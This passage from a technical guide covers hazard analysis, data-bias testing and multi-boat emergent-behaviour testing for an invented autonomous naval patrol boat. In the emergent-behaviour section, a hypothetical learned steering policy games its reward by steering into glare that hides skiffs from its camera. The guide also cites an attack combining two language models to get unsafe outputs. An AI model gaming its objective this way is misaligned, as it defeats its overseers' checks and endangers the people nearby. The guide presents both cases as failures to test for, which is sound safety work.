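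The forward trace also has to continue beyond the boat. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy points out that odd behaviour that is harmless to the machine may still lead a person or another system to do something dangerous. Braking hard for a skiff that is not there does not damage the boat, but a water taxi close behind may swerve into a moored yacht.

### The US Navy's work on machine-learning functions

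*Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) applies the standard American hazard analysis methods to a fictional programme in which two robots carry hazardous packages to one recipient and must arrive together. A neural network, trained largely on synthetic images, recognises the recipient from the side. Delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap. The recipient leaves after the first package, so a robot that arrives late may hand its package to someone else even though its navigation works.

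Functional hazard analysis had no gap in identifying which functions mattered for safety. Under MIL-STD-882E, an analyst combines the severity of the possible mishap with the software's degree of control to determine how much checking the software needs. Neither input depends on whether the function is learned. For a catastrophic hazard, autonomous or semi-autonomous software receives the most demanding rating, which requires analysis of the code itself. Software with an independent backup receives the next rating down.

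The analysts added three columns to the usual table. In the first, they record whether the function is an "AI type", which requires at least one of two possible points. A function gets one point if its developers built it on approximations, such as simulated data, and one if they used a sample of a larger population. The patrol boat's classifier scores at least one because its training images cover only some of the craft that could enter the harbour. A straight line fitted to a few measurements would also score, as would almost any learned component. The test is useful for flagging functions that need further questions, but it does little to rank them.

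The other two columns are more useful. In one, the team explains why conventional code cannot do the job. On the patrol boat, such code could do part of the job, since most buoys stay at charted positions that the software could look up. In the other, the team explains why no person or conventional device can check the output. If there is no such check, the team must document the technique's weaknesses, where the training data came from, and whether an outsider will review them.

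For the more detailed analysis of each subsystem, Nagy and Sivapragasam add questions about corrupted inputs and how developers gather training data. With the boat, analysts would ask whether the training photographs include any taken through a salt-smeared lens, whether the developers can find enough of them, and whether artificial smears look like real ones.

Devoid and Middendorf, who work for the safety contractor A-P-T Research, argue that a software safety programme cannot deal with learned components on its own. This conflicts with the Navy's finding less than it appears to, because a conventional analysis can show that missing a skiff would be catastrophic without revealing that the training set contains hardly any skiffs. Neither paper provides strong evidence, however. Devoid and Middendorf describe their firm's process but report no trial of it, and the Navy analysts were still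 building their fictional system when they published.

### An STPA pass for the patrol boat

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, or STPA, treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents happen when the people and devices that should keep a system within safe limits give a wrong command, a late one or none at all, which can happen without anything breaking. The Department of Defense recommends STPA for autonomous systems and follows the four steps in Nancy Leveson and John Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018). *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), a survey of work on autonomous ships, cites as an advantage that STPA doesn't need a large accident record, which the navy lacks for its new boat.

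The first step is to list the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. For the patrol boat, the losses are death or injury on the water, damage to vessels, and an unwatched harbour. STPA counts a failed mission as a loss, so the term is wider than "mishap". Two hazards are enough for this pass:

- **H1:** The boat, under way, does not give way to a small civilian craft in its path.
- **H2:** Patrol boats take up water that other vessels need to manoeuvre.

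The team turns each hazard into a safety constraint by reversing it. H1, for example, becomes "the boat must give way to every small civilian craft in its path".

The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and what information comes back:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Project team | Approves models; sets ODD limits | Trial results, incident reports, weekly tallies |
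| Operator ashore | Assigns patrol areas; stops boats | Position and labelled video by radio |
| Steering rules | Set course and speed | Classifier labels, radar contacts, position |

The drawing also shows which connections are missing. Nothing links the steering rules of one patrol boat to those of another.

In the third step, the team looks for unsafe control actions. STPA has four categories of these, which work much like guide words but apply to commands:

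| Category | Steering rules: give way | Operator: stop |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Boat holds its course towards a skiff | Operator lets the boat run on towards a skiff |
| Given when unsafe | Boat turns for a phantom skiff, into a water taxi's path | Operator stops the boat in a channel with a ferry close behind |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Boat turns with the skiff thirty metres ahead | Command arrives after a radio delay |
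| Too long or too short | Boat turns back before the skiff is clear | Operator releases the boat while the skiff is still ahead |

A team could easily have treated the stop command as safe in every case. The ferry shows that it is not.

In the fourth step, analysts work out how each unsafe action could come about. The resulting *causal scenarios* supply the log's causal factors. For example, the boat may hold its course towards a skiff because the classifier labels the skiff as open water. The local craft may have changed since training, or the training set may never have had enough skiffs. The same error may keep the operator from stopping the boat, because her screen shows video with the classifier's labels and the skiff has no box around it. The log had listed her stop command as a control, but the scenario shows that it depends partly on the classifier it should back up.

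Another scenario involves no classifier error. Suppose the developers try to reduce false alarms by adding a rule that the boat gives way only when radar confirms a camera detection. The classifier labels the skiff correctly, but the radar misses it, as expected with a low wooden boat. The software applies the rule as written, so the boat holds its course.

Component methods tend to miss this kind of failure. In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), the analyst considers how each part can fail and traces the consequences upwards. In the radar case, no part has failed, so the analyst has nowhere to start. More generally, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) argue in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that AI can create risk in a control system even when every component behaves as intended. FMEA is still worth doing. *Integrating Software FMEA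 and STPA*, a study of autonomous ships, uses FMEA to find faults inside software modules, such as unstable algorithms, and STPA to find inconsistent or incomplete data passing between them.

In the last scenario, the two patrol boats weave across the channel because each boat's rules assume that the other craft will hold a steady course. An analyst whose diagram includes only one boat will not find this scenario. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts for AI do not yet cover systems with several AI agents or without a single controller. The Department of Defense refers analysts to Johnson (2017) and Kopeikin (2024), who extend STPA to teams and coordination.

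The completeness of an STPA therefore depends on the people who carry it out, and the Department warns that the quality of results may vary widely with their knowledge of the method and of the system. A group of software engineers might not know that fishermen here tow a second skiff on a long line, and they would not learn it from STPA's categories of unsafe action. At least one person who works on that water should take part in the analysis. STPA also gives no probabilities, so each risk has to be rated some other way.

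The Department's guidebook's best evidence for STPA is its account of a case study by Bowers and Thomas (2023). A team of experts applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft under neural-network control, after the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but before the flight tests. They found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight test procedures. One issue was an ambiguous handover between the human and the autonomy, and another was that the manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe might itself be unsafe. The guidebook does not mention any comparison with a team that spent the same hours using another method, so some of the findings may be due to the additional expert review rather than to STPA.

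### Three entries for the log

The pass produces these entries for the patrol boat. All details are invented.

| Field | Model drift | Data bias | Emergent behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Fishermen change to low grey plastic boats, which the classifier increasingly labels as open water | Most training photographs come from a marina in July, so the classifier misses wooden skiffs from the first day | Each boat's rules assume that the other craft holds a steady course |
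| Hazard | H1: boat does not give way to a small civilian craft | H1: boat does not give way to a small civilian craft | H2: two patrol boats weave across the channel and take up water that others need |
| Mishap | Collision, with death or injury aboard the small craft | Collision, with death or injury aboard the small craft | Collision among the vessels in the channel, with death or injury |
| Proposed control | Lower speed near moorings; regular checks on recorded video | New photographs of skiffs before service; no patrols near fishing moorings until the classifier passes new tests | Fixed priority between patrol boats; one boat at a time in the narrow channel |
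| Warning sign | Operators report more craft that the classifier missed | Trials show a lower recognition rate for skiffs than for yachts | A boat reverses its turn twice within two minutes near another patrol boat |
| Owner | In-service safety manager | Classifier project manager | Harbour operations officer |

The drift and bias entries share H1, so they have a single risk rating, which must also cover the radar rule and the labelled video. Drift and bias have separate entries because their owners and warning signs differ. A trial before service can expose the shortage of skiffs in the training data, but the fishing fleet may not start to change until the third year.

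### From the log to a safety case: SACE and AMLAS

"Give way to every small civilian craft" is a sound constraint, but the classifier's developers cannot test a model against it. The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for addressing this problem in six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety case, following a standard pattern of argument.

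The first two stages connect the hazard log to the model. In the guidance's road example, the component must identify pedestrians at a crossing in their correct position when the car is 50 metres away. For the model, this means that the box it draws around each pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. On the patrol boat, the component might have to label any small craft in the boat's path by the time it is 200 metres away, which leaves a little under twenty seconds at full speed. The model might then have to recognise 99% of craft of each type at that distance (the 200 metres and the 99% are invented). The team may set a lower requirement for the classifier if a conventional sensor can also find the craft. It may also take the operator into account, provided it allows for people's tendency to trust automation too much.

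AMLAS covers only the learned component, and mainly models that developers train on labelled data before service. Its safety argument explicitly assumes that the requirements it receives from the wider system are correct. If the hazard analysis missed the swimmer, the team could complete every stage and still produce a safety case for a boat that runs over swimmers. The method also takes considerable work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to emergency braking for pedestrians, reports that the process yields 34 pieces of safety evidence.

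York's other method, SACE, covers the autonomous system as a whole. McDermid and colleagues describe eight phases: operating context, hazardous scenarios, a concept of safe operation, requirements, design, failures, operation outside the intended context, and verification. They consider working scenario by scenario the only realistic way to identify hazards in complex surroundings. For the patrol boat, the team would write scenarios for a regatta, a fog bank and a fishing fleet returning at dusk, and apply STPA to each.

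SACE's main addition to the methods above is the phase on operation outside the intended context. McDermid and colleagues intend it for when handing control back to a person would be impracticable or unethical. Under the ODD table, the boat slows down in poor visibility. SACE also requires the team to show that a slow boat in a foggy shipping lane is safe. The *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) reached version 1.1 in July 2026, and new projects should use that version.

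A small project could reasonably begin with the ODD table, the prompts and one STPA pass, then use AMLAS for the classifier and add SACE's phase on leaving the intended context. Doing everything in full would create too much paperwork for the patrol boat, and the people who know the harbour have limited time.

### How the analysis goes wrong

Vague operational design domains (ODDs) are common. The Department of Defense reports that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, incomplete or untestable. If the patrol boat's ODD reads "moderate seas and good visibility", two operators will disagree about whether today qualifies, and the boat's software cannot check. If the classifier later begins to miss more skiffs, nobody can tell whether it has drifted or the boats have been going out in worse weather, because no record shows which patrols stayed within the limits.

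Another common mistake is to log "AI error" as a single cause, which gives the entry's owner nothing specific to do. A shortage of skiff images requires more photographs, a missing label for swimmers requires a new class, and the radar rule requires a change to ordinary code. Devoid and Middendorf examine the system, the operating domain, the data and the model separately, and a team can use those four headings to break up an "AI error" already in its log.

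Larwood and colleagues want analysis such as STPA done during design, when a team can still change the system itself. In the aircraft case, STPA came after the mandatory reviews, and the changes that the Department reports were to test procedures. Teams also tend to do the analysis once, for a review, and then file it. The log should therefore state reasons to reopen it, such as a retrained model, a new camera, a different patrol area, a near miss, or a type of craft that appears in the weekly tally but not in the test photographs. The emergent-behaviour entry is based on two patrol boats, so the harbour operations officer should reopen it before the navy sends a third.

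## Checking training data for bias

The patrol boat's hazard log lists data bias because most of the classifier's training photographs come from a marina in July. The bias is only suspected so far, and nobody yet knows how many fishing boats the classifier misses or whether the developers' own tests could have revealed the problem. To find out, the team has to trace where the photographs came from and then measure the classifier's errors separately for each type of craft.

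### Two meanings of bias

Data bias, as defined earlier, is statistical bias. In the social sense, a biased system treats some group of people unfairly. In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2024) call these the neutral and value-laden accounts. On the neutral account, a self-driving car trained on London streets is biased towards London, which does no harm while the car stays there. On the value-laden account, bias is always bad and reflects unfair practices in society. People who use the neutral account mostly want reliable systems, while those who use the value-laden account mostly want to prevent discrimination.

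The marina photographs have both kinds of bias. They contain too few fishing boats, so they misrepresent the harbour. If the yacht owners are mostly rich and the fishermen mostly poor (an invented detail, like the rest of the boat example), the poorer users also bear nearly all the extra risk of collision. An engineer can correct the shortage of fishing boats without asking who uses them, although asking may help her find it.

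A representative sample can also leave a small group worse off. If reed canoes make up 1% of both the traffic and the photographs, the classifier has few examples of them to learn from.

### How bias gets into a dataset

The way images are sampled limits everything done with them later. The photographs were taken at a convenient marina in sunny July weather, so they may not represent other places or conditions. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of software that learns what a protected civilian building looks like from Western churches. The patrol boat could have a less obvious version of this fault if the photographer discarded blurred pictures, since that would probably remove more pictures of low boats in a swell than of yachts.

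The training images may also come from a different sensor than the one the system will use. A photo taken from a quay shows a skiff from above, while the patrol boat's camera records it edge-on and through spray. In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence gives matching sensors as an example of a requirement for accurate data.

Labelling errors do the most damage when they are consistent. Suppose the labellers work far from the sea, mistake distant skiffs for driftwood and label those photographs "open water". The classifier will learn to do the same. If they also label the test photographs, the test will count those wrong answers as correct. A local fisherman should therefore relabel a sample of both the training and test photographs, and the team should count the disagreements by type of craft.

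Old decisions are a free source of labels, but a classifier trained on them also learns their mistakes. The navy may have years of video from crewed patrols, along with the lookouts' reports. Wherever a lookout missed a skiff, the log records an empty sea, so the classifier learns to repeat the lookouts' misses, and a test against the same log counts those misses as correct. Blanchard and Bruun describe a similar problem in targeting data. A dataset may correctly record where forces have targeted terrorist cells, but if those forces watched some communities more closely than others, the dataset will also reflect that difference in surveillance.

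Synthetic images can fill gaps in the training data for craft that are hard to photograph. The Ministry advises caution in paragraph 163 because an AI system can respond to different features of an image than a person does. A computer-generated skiff may look real to engineers but have a texture along its edge that no real skiff has. The team can train on synthetic images, but it should test the trained system on real ones.

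Some cues in training data match the label only by accident. If every photograph of a skiff includes the same stone jetty, the classifier may learn to recognise the jetty instead of the skiff. A quick test is to cover the skiff in the picture. If the classifier still answers "small civilian craft", it is using the background. Developers sometimes introduce a similar fault when they choose a proxy, an easily measured substitute for something hard to measure. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (August 2025) gives the example of using phone activity as a proxy for the presence of civilians, which misses people with little access to phones.

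### What the data rules require

In paragraph 157 of JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence recommends that teams demonstrate four properties of their data:

| Property | Meaning | Question for the patrol boat |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The data suit the intended behaviour within the ODD | Do the photographs show craft under way in the harbour approaches? |
| Complete | They cover the range of possible inputs and reflect real-world distributions | Do they include every season and type of craft? |
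| Balanced | The mix suits the model, which may mean extra examples of rare classes | Are there enough fishing boats to learn from? |
| Accurate | They reflect the real application closely enough | Did the same type of camera take them, and are the labels right? |

Completeness and balance conflict because reed canoes are rare in the harbour's traffic, so a dataset with plenty of them no longer matches that traffic. To resolve this, the team can add extra canoes to the training data. For verification, it can collect enough examples of each vessel type to measure performance on that type, then weight the results by the real traffic.

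Paragraph 158 requires separate training, test and verification sets, but these can share a bias. Developers often split one collection, and in paragraph 159 the Ministry advises them to check that each part has the same characteristics as the whole. If the whole collection came from a marina in July, the classifier will do well in the test but fail at sea, because it was trained and tested only on marina data. To remedy this, paragraph 160 recommends collecting verification data separately where possible, with cases inside, on and beyond the limits of the ODD. The patrol boat's contract should make this recommendation binding.

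American testers have a stronger rule. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), developers train a model on one dataset, tune it on a validation set and share a test set with the testers. The testers also keep an independent test set, which shares no items with the other datasets and which developers never see. It must represent operations and include examples unlike the training data. The programme manager must give the testers the developers' own datasets.

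The British and American names for datasets can confuse people working on joint projects. The British "test data", which developers use to decide when a model has learned enough, come closest to the American validation set. The British "verification data" correspond to the American independent test set.

The American rule also has gaps. Two photographs of the same skiff, taken a second apart, count as different items, so a team could put one in the training set and the other in the independent set and still comply. Dividing the data by boat and by day prevents this. The Department also allows synthetic images in the independent set, so in principle the classifier could pass without being tested on a single image of a real fishing boat. Test plans must at least state which data are real.

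Both governments want records of where the data came from. The Ministry requires teams to record provenance from collection onwards (paragraph 161), including for third-party data (paragraph 202). The Department asks for *data cards*, short documents that describe how a dataset was collected, labelled and processed. For the patrol boat, the record for each photograph needs the date, place, camera, labeller's name and any editing. With those fields in a spreadsheet, someone could work out in an afternoon, before any test, how many photographs came from the marina in July.

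### A good average and a bad result for fishing boats

In the invented verification test, the classifier meets 5,000 craft. *Recall* is the share of craft actually present that it recognises.

| Craft | Encounters | Recognised | Missed | Recall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common craft | 4,800 | 4,704 | 96 | 98% | 97.6–98.4% |
| Low fishing boats | 200 | 140 | 60 | 70% | 63–76% |
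| All craft | 5,000 | 4,844 | 156 | 96.9% | 96.4–97.3% |

The confidence interval is the range of true recall rates that fit the result reasonably well, given how many craft the team tested. For all craft together, it is about one point wide. This is less reassuring than it looks, because the interval accounts only for chance in which encounters were sampled. Testing more encounters in the same proportions would narrow it further without helping the fishermen.

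The proportions are wrong for the patrol area. Fishing boats make up 4% of the test and, in this example, 40% of the traffic. If *s* is their share of the traffic, then:

overall recall = (1 − *s*) × 98% + *s* × 70%

If fishing boats make up 4% of encounters, the classifier's overall success rate is 96.9%. If they make up 40%, it is 58.8% + 28.0% = 86.8%. Misses rise from 3.1% to 13.2% of encounters, more than four times as many, with the same classifier on the same day. At the higher share, it would miss 132 of every 1,000 craft, including 120 fishing boats.

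The estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 200 fishing boats. If the true recall for fishing boats is between 63% and 76%, the overall miss rate is between about 16% and 11%. Even the lower rate is far above the 3.1% estimated from the test average, so the team can act on the result without waiting for more data. Because a miss does not always lead to a collision, the team estimates the likelihood of collision separately, in the risk rating.

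The calculation is valid only if the fishing boats in the test resemble those in the patrol area and the encounters are independent. A camera that takes ten pictures a second can produce 200 images of one boat in twenty seconds. Those images would support a claim about that boat, but the interval above assumes 200 separate encounters. Even separate encounters provide less information if the same dozen boats keep coming back.

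The safety requirement suggested earlier for the patrol boat was 99% recall for every type of craft. Neither group meets it. The test was also too small to show 99% recall for fishing boats. Even with no misses in 200 encounters, the team could claim with 95% confidence only that recall was above 98.5%. To support 99%, it would need 299 encounters without a miss. The team should work out how many encounters it needs before the trial, while it can still book more days at sea.

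### Measured evidence

The best-known measurements of this pattern come from civilian software. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries to test three commercial programs that labelled faces as male or female. The programs were right about 88% to 94% of the time overall, but as with the fishing boats, the average hid a group for which the software worked badly. The error rate for darker-skinned women reached 34.7%, while no program exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

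Blanchard and Bruun cite the study as evidence about facial recognition, but it tested gender classification on official portraits. The study shows that large gaps between groups can occur in commercial products, but it doesn't estimate their size for a wet camera used to detect skiffs in 2026. Blanchard and Bruun describe the effects of bias in military AI as relatively underexplored and report no error rates for a military system. Until armed forces publish such rates, a project has to rely on its own subgroup tests.

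### Civilians, combatants and the law

Social bias matters most when a system helps choose targets. International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to attack only military objectives. SIPRI identifies two ways bias can undermine compliance with these rules.

In a *misidentification*, the system mistakes a protected person or object for a lawful target, which bears directly on the duty to distinguish between the two. If the training data link groups of young men carrying weapons to enemy fighters, the system may identify a hunting party or a celebration with gunfire as a target. In a *failure to identify*, the system fails to detect civilians, such as people in wheelchairs, if its training images included none. A commander may then underestimate the harm an attack would cause and breach the rule of proportionality,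 which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

The patrol boat's missed skiffs are failures to identify. If the navy armed the boat and trained the classifier to find hostile craft, it would also have to test for misidentification. The classifier might, for example, label fishermen as hostile because they carry rifles for protection against pirates.

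Surrender is hard to deal with in both law and training data. The experts whom SIPRI consulted discussed a weapon instructed not to attack anyone with both arms raised. Several objected that gestures of surrender vary between cultures. Surrenders are also rare, so datasets hold few examples. The makeup of the population can also change during a war. SIPRI cites figures showing that people with disabilities make up about 16% of the population in peacetime and as much as 30% in conflict. A system that misses them more often than it misses other people will then perform worse overall, as the patrol boat does where fishing boats are common.

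Whether a biased result violates international humanitarian law depends largely on whether the armed forces could reasonably have foreseen the bias and whether they took all feasible precautions. Negligence can be enough to breach the duty to take precautions. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025), by two SIPRI researchers, identifies precautions as the principle that bias most affects. Subgroup testing therefore matters legally. If a test shows that a system recognises only 70% of fishing boats, the navy cannot later call its failure to recognise them unforeseeable. A navy that ran no such test is hardly in a safer legal position, since it would have to explain why it didn't.

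Humanitarian law forbids "adverse distinction" (discrimination on grounds such as race or religion) against people in a force's power, for example prisoners. States and lawyers have not settled whether the ban also covers targeting.

SIPRI based its study on published literature, five interviews and a workshop in Stockholm in February 2025, where 15 experts worked through hypothetical cases. The study is a good guide to how bias could lead to unlawful harm, but it cannot establish how often that happens.

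### Remedies and what they cost

Targeted collection is usually the best remedy because it adds information. The navy could mount the patrol boat's camera at the fishing moorings for a few weeks in winter and record the fleet leaving at dawn. This takes time and money, and may lose the goodwill of the fishermen, who could reasonably ask who keeps the pictures. Data that fit a place better often require closer observation of the people who live there, and some of SIPRI's experts regard surveillance as a drawback of such data.

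*Reweighting* uses the photographs the team already has. If fishing boats make up 4% of the training data and 40% of the traffic, each photograph of one gets a weight of 40 ÷ 4 = 10, and each photograph of a common craft gets 60 ÷ 96 = 0.625. During training, an error on one fishing boat then counts as much as the same error on sixteen common craft. Reweighting adds no new examples of fishing boats, however. A wrong label on a fishing boat also counts sixteen times as much, so the labels need checking first.

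*Worst-group training* concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest error, whereas ordinary training reduces the average error over all examples. It needs a group label on every training photograph, and a large network may memorise the few photographs of fishing boats in the training data. The network may also become worse at recognising common craft.

Suppose one of these methods raises recall for fishing boats from 70% to 85% and lowers it for common craft from 98% to 97%. Overall recall rises from 86.8% to 92.2% in the patrol area, but falls from 96.9% to 96.5% on the original test mix. A team that chose between models by their average on the test mix would therefore reject the one that works better in the patrol area.

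Narrower operating limits take effect at once and need no new model. The hazard log already includes a proposal to keep the patrol boat away from the fishing moorings until the classifier passes new tests. The team should define such a limit by place or time, not by the average miss rate. If the boat patrolled only where fishing boats were 10% of the traffic, the average miss rate would fall from 13.2% to 4.8%, but each fishing boat it met would still have a 30% chance of going unrecognised. The drawback of a limit by place or time is that part of the harbour goes unwatched.

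For the patrol boat, the sensible order is to impose the limit now, collect photographs over the winter, and try reweighting on the larger dataset. The team then needs new test data, because the fishing boats that the classifier missed are no longer an independent test once developers have studied them.

### What subgroup tests miss

Some classes are too rare or too dangerous to test in quantity. A claim of 99% recall for swimmers would need at least 299 encounters, and few navies will put a person in front of an uncrewed boat that many times. Dummies help, but the team must then show that the classifier responds to a dummy as it does to a person. If the team cannot show this, it should record swimmer recognition as unproven and rely on other controls.

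Secrecy can leave the tester without the necessary records. A supplier may treat its training data as a trade secret. Some government officials told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to those data, but it is unclear how many states would hold to that. Governments also restrict access. Under paragraph 168 of JSP 936, a model built from classified data must carry at least the same classification, which reduces the number of outsiders who can examine it. Suppliers also increasingly build on large general-purpose models that private firms trained for other uses, and those firms could not have known about this harbour.

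Unknown subgroups are the hardest problem, because the table above required somebody to think of "low fishing boat" as a category. Reviewing every miss partly addresses this. Fishing boats were 4% of the encounters but 38% of the misses (60 of 156), so a person looking through the missed images would probably notice them even without a category for them. The same review might also reveal misses involving wet rubber or boats with the sun behind them. It will not reveal a type of craft that was not in the test, so the team depends on the operators' weekly tally of traffic to find those.

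Dividing the results into many subgroups also makes misleading findings more likely. If the team examines forty subgroups, about two of the 95% intervals will miss the true value by chance. Small subgroups also produce wide intervals. If 20 of the fishing boats appeared at dusk and the classifier recognised 14, the interval for its recognition rate at dusk would run from about 48% to 85%. The team should choose its main subgroups before the test and treat any surprising result as a reason to collect more data on that subgroup.

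### The dispute over social fairness

American policy on social fairness changed in January 2026. The Department of Defense had promised in 2023 to minimise unintended bias, and the 2024 text of its test manual lists "equitable", defined as fair and unbiased operation, among five ethical principles that inform the evaluation. On 9 January, the renamed Department of War (2026) issued a memorandum on AI strategy. According to Defense One (2026), the memorandum bans models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers to users' prompts, and states that diversity, equity and inclusion have no place in the Department.

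Secretary Pete Hegseth went further in a speech that Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) dates to 12 January. "Gone are the days of equitable AI", he said, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He redefined responsible AI as truthful capabilities that the Department uses securely and within the law, and argued that social aims "constrain and confuse" the military use of AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) traces the wider policy to a July 2025 order against ideological bias in the models that federal agencies use.

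The new policy memorandum calls for benchmarks of "model objectivity" within 90 days, as a main criterion for buying. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* includes the objection that objectivity is much harder to define than this suggests, for example when a model assesses an enemy's intentions.

Those who want the policy to cover fairness start with the people harmed by a system's errors. Blanchard and Bruun propose defining military bias by unjustified differences in how a system behaves towards social groups, because these differences worry the states that raise the subject. The Ministry of Defence counts discrimination as a harm, and in paragraph 67 requires a culture in which diverse teams feel safe to discuss problems. Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, argues that AI amplifies human bias and wants states to question military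 AI altogether, an objection that better training data would not resolve.

The dispute affects the patrol boat less than the rhetoric suggests. The memorandum's ban concerns models that answer prompts, which the boat's classifier does not do. A classifier that reports open water where there is a fishing boat is wrong, so an American team can justify every test described here on grounds of accuracy. For targeting, the team can also cite the law of war, which the new policy leaves in force.

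The two policies could lead to different decisions once a system meets its requirement. Suppose a later classifier recognises 99.9% of yachts and 99.1% of fishing boats. Both figures meet the requirement, but a fishing boat is nine times as likely as a yacht to go unrecognised. A British team must analyse this gap as a possible unwanted bias under paragraph 69. An American team would still count the collisions in its risk assessment, but the January policy gives it no evident reason to treat the gap itself as a fault. Either team can show both figures to the official who accepts the risk.

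## Testing for emergent behaviour

Subgroup tests measure a single classifier. Two patrol boats could still weave across a channel even if the classifier recognised every craft in the harbour, so the team also has to test boats together. All figures for the boats in this section are invented.

### Four sources of emergent behaviour

A single program trained towards a score can behave in ways its developers did not intend. The patrol boat's steering *policy*, the rule by which it chooses its next action, is hand-written, but suppose the developers replaced it with one that learns by trial and reward in a simulator. It gains points for covering its patrol area and loses points for passing within fifty metres of any craft the camera has detected. The policy could learn to steer into the sun near the moorings, where glare hides the skiffs from the camera and close passes lose no points. It would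 meet its stated objective while endangering the fishermen. Engineers call this *specification gaming*. To catch it, testers compare the score with an independent measure, such as the true distance between hulls, and watch recordings of the highest-scoring runs. American teams must plan such tests themselves because Manual 5000.101 excludes reinforcement learning.

Components of one system can also interact badly even when each has passed its own tests. Suppose the boat's classifier, steering rules and hull have all passed. The camera detects a skiff ahead, and the boat slows from twenty knots to twelve. Many fast hulls raise their bows at that speed. The camera now points too high and loses the skiff, so the steering rules treat the water as open and the boat speeds up. The bow drops and the skiff reappears, closer than before.

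When several friendly systems work together, problems may arise from something they share, such as a radio channel. For example, a patrol boat might send higher-quality video when it sees something suspicious, and its radio link might cope well when the boat is tested alone. But if ten boats turn to look at the same speedboat, their video fills the channel and the operators' stop commands arrive late.

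People can also cause emergent behaviour, whether they work with the boats or against them. Larwood and colleagues explain that an operator and a machine each run their own decision loop, often at different speeds, and that a conflict between the operator's intent and the machine's goals can produce emergent behaviour. For example, an operator sends a boat to check on a drifting kayak, the steering rules turn the boat away to keep clear, and she repeats the command. A smuggler who knows that the boat always gives way could exploit the same rules by using two inflatables to herd it out of the channel.

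### Why passing component tests is not enough

Engineers usually test parts first, then assemblies, and count the earlier results as evidence for the later stages. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, this works only if a component behaves after installation much as it did in its test, and if engineers can work out the behaviour of the whole from its parts and their specified interactions.

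The weaving boats meet neither condition. Each boat passed its give-way test against a craft that held a steady course, but in the channel the other boat reacts to its every turn. Nobody can work out their joint behaviour from a specification either, because none covers how one boat's steering rules should respond to another's.

Faults can also grow as they pass from one component to the next. Larwood and colleagues warn that two unstable components in series may amplify an instability, while a component with *hysteresis*, which changes its output only after its input has moved by a set margin, can damp it. If the classifier's label flickers and the steering rules react to every change, the boat will swerve, and a neighbouring boat that reacts to every swerve will make the instability worse.

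The command-and-control study cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two language models, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The attacker chose the combination to do harm, so the experiment does not provide a failure rate for cooperating boats. It does show that two components that test well individually can form an unsafe system.

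### Ten boats make 45 pairs

In a fleet of ten, each boat can meet nine others. Counting each pair once gives 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs. Suppose that any given pair interacts badly once in 10,000 missions, independently of the other pairs. The chance that at least one pair does so during a mission is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁴⁵ ≈ 0.45%

That is about one mission in 223. If the fleet goes out once a day, the navy should expect one or two such missions a year.

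Single-boat trials cannot reveal bad interactions between boats. With two boats out, the team would need 29,956 missions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, which would take 82 years at one mission a day. With all ten out, it would need 666 missions, or about 22 months.

If the navy gives the boats patrol areas in a line, so that each boat meets only its neighbours, nine pairs can meet instead of 45 and the figure falls to 0.09%.

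The weakest assumption in the calculation is that pairs fail independently, because all the boats run the same software in the same weather. If bad interactions cluster, fewer missions go wrong, but several pairs fail at once in those that do. In the extreme case, all 45 pairs fail together in one mission out of 10,000, which might be worse for the harbour than 45 separate incidents. If the rate for each pair is right, the share of bad missions cannot exceed 45/10,000, or 0.45%, however the failures cluster.

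That rate may change with the size of the fleet, because a boat that turns away from one neighbour in a crowded channel may turn towards another. Ten boats also make 120 groups of three, which two-boat trials do not test.

### Simulation and automated failure search

Simulation is the only practical way to run tens of thousands of missions. If a computer simulates a two-boat mission in ten seconds, 30,000 missions take about three and a half days. The simulated boats should run the real steering software, since a simplified copy may leave out the rule that causes the weaving.

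If each run uses random conditions, the share of runs that fail is an estimate of the failure rate, but a poor one when failures are rare. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the team would expect three failures in 30,000 runs, and a count of three is compatible with any rate from about one in 48,000 to one in 3,400. To estimate the rate to within 20%, the team needs about 96 failures, which means nearly a million runs.

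*Adaptive stress testing* looks for failures directly. A search program controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as wrong labels, gusts and the movements of other craft, and learns from earlier runs which ones bring the boats closer to a collision. Each disturbance *x* has a probability *p(x)* under a model of normal conditions. Among the sequences that end in a collision, the program looks for the one with the largest value of:

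log *p(x₁)* + log *p(x₂)* + … + log *p(x_T)*

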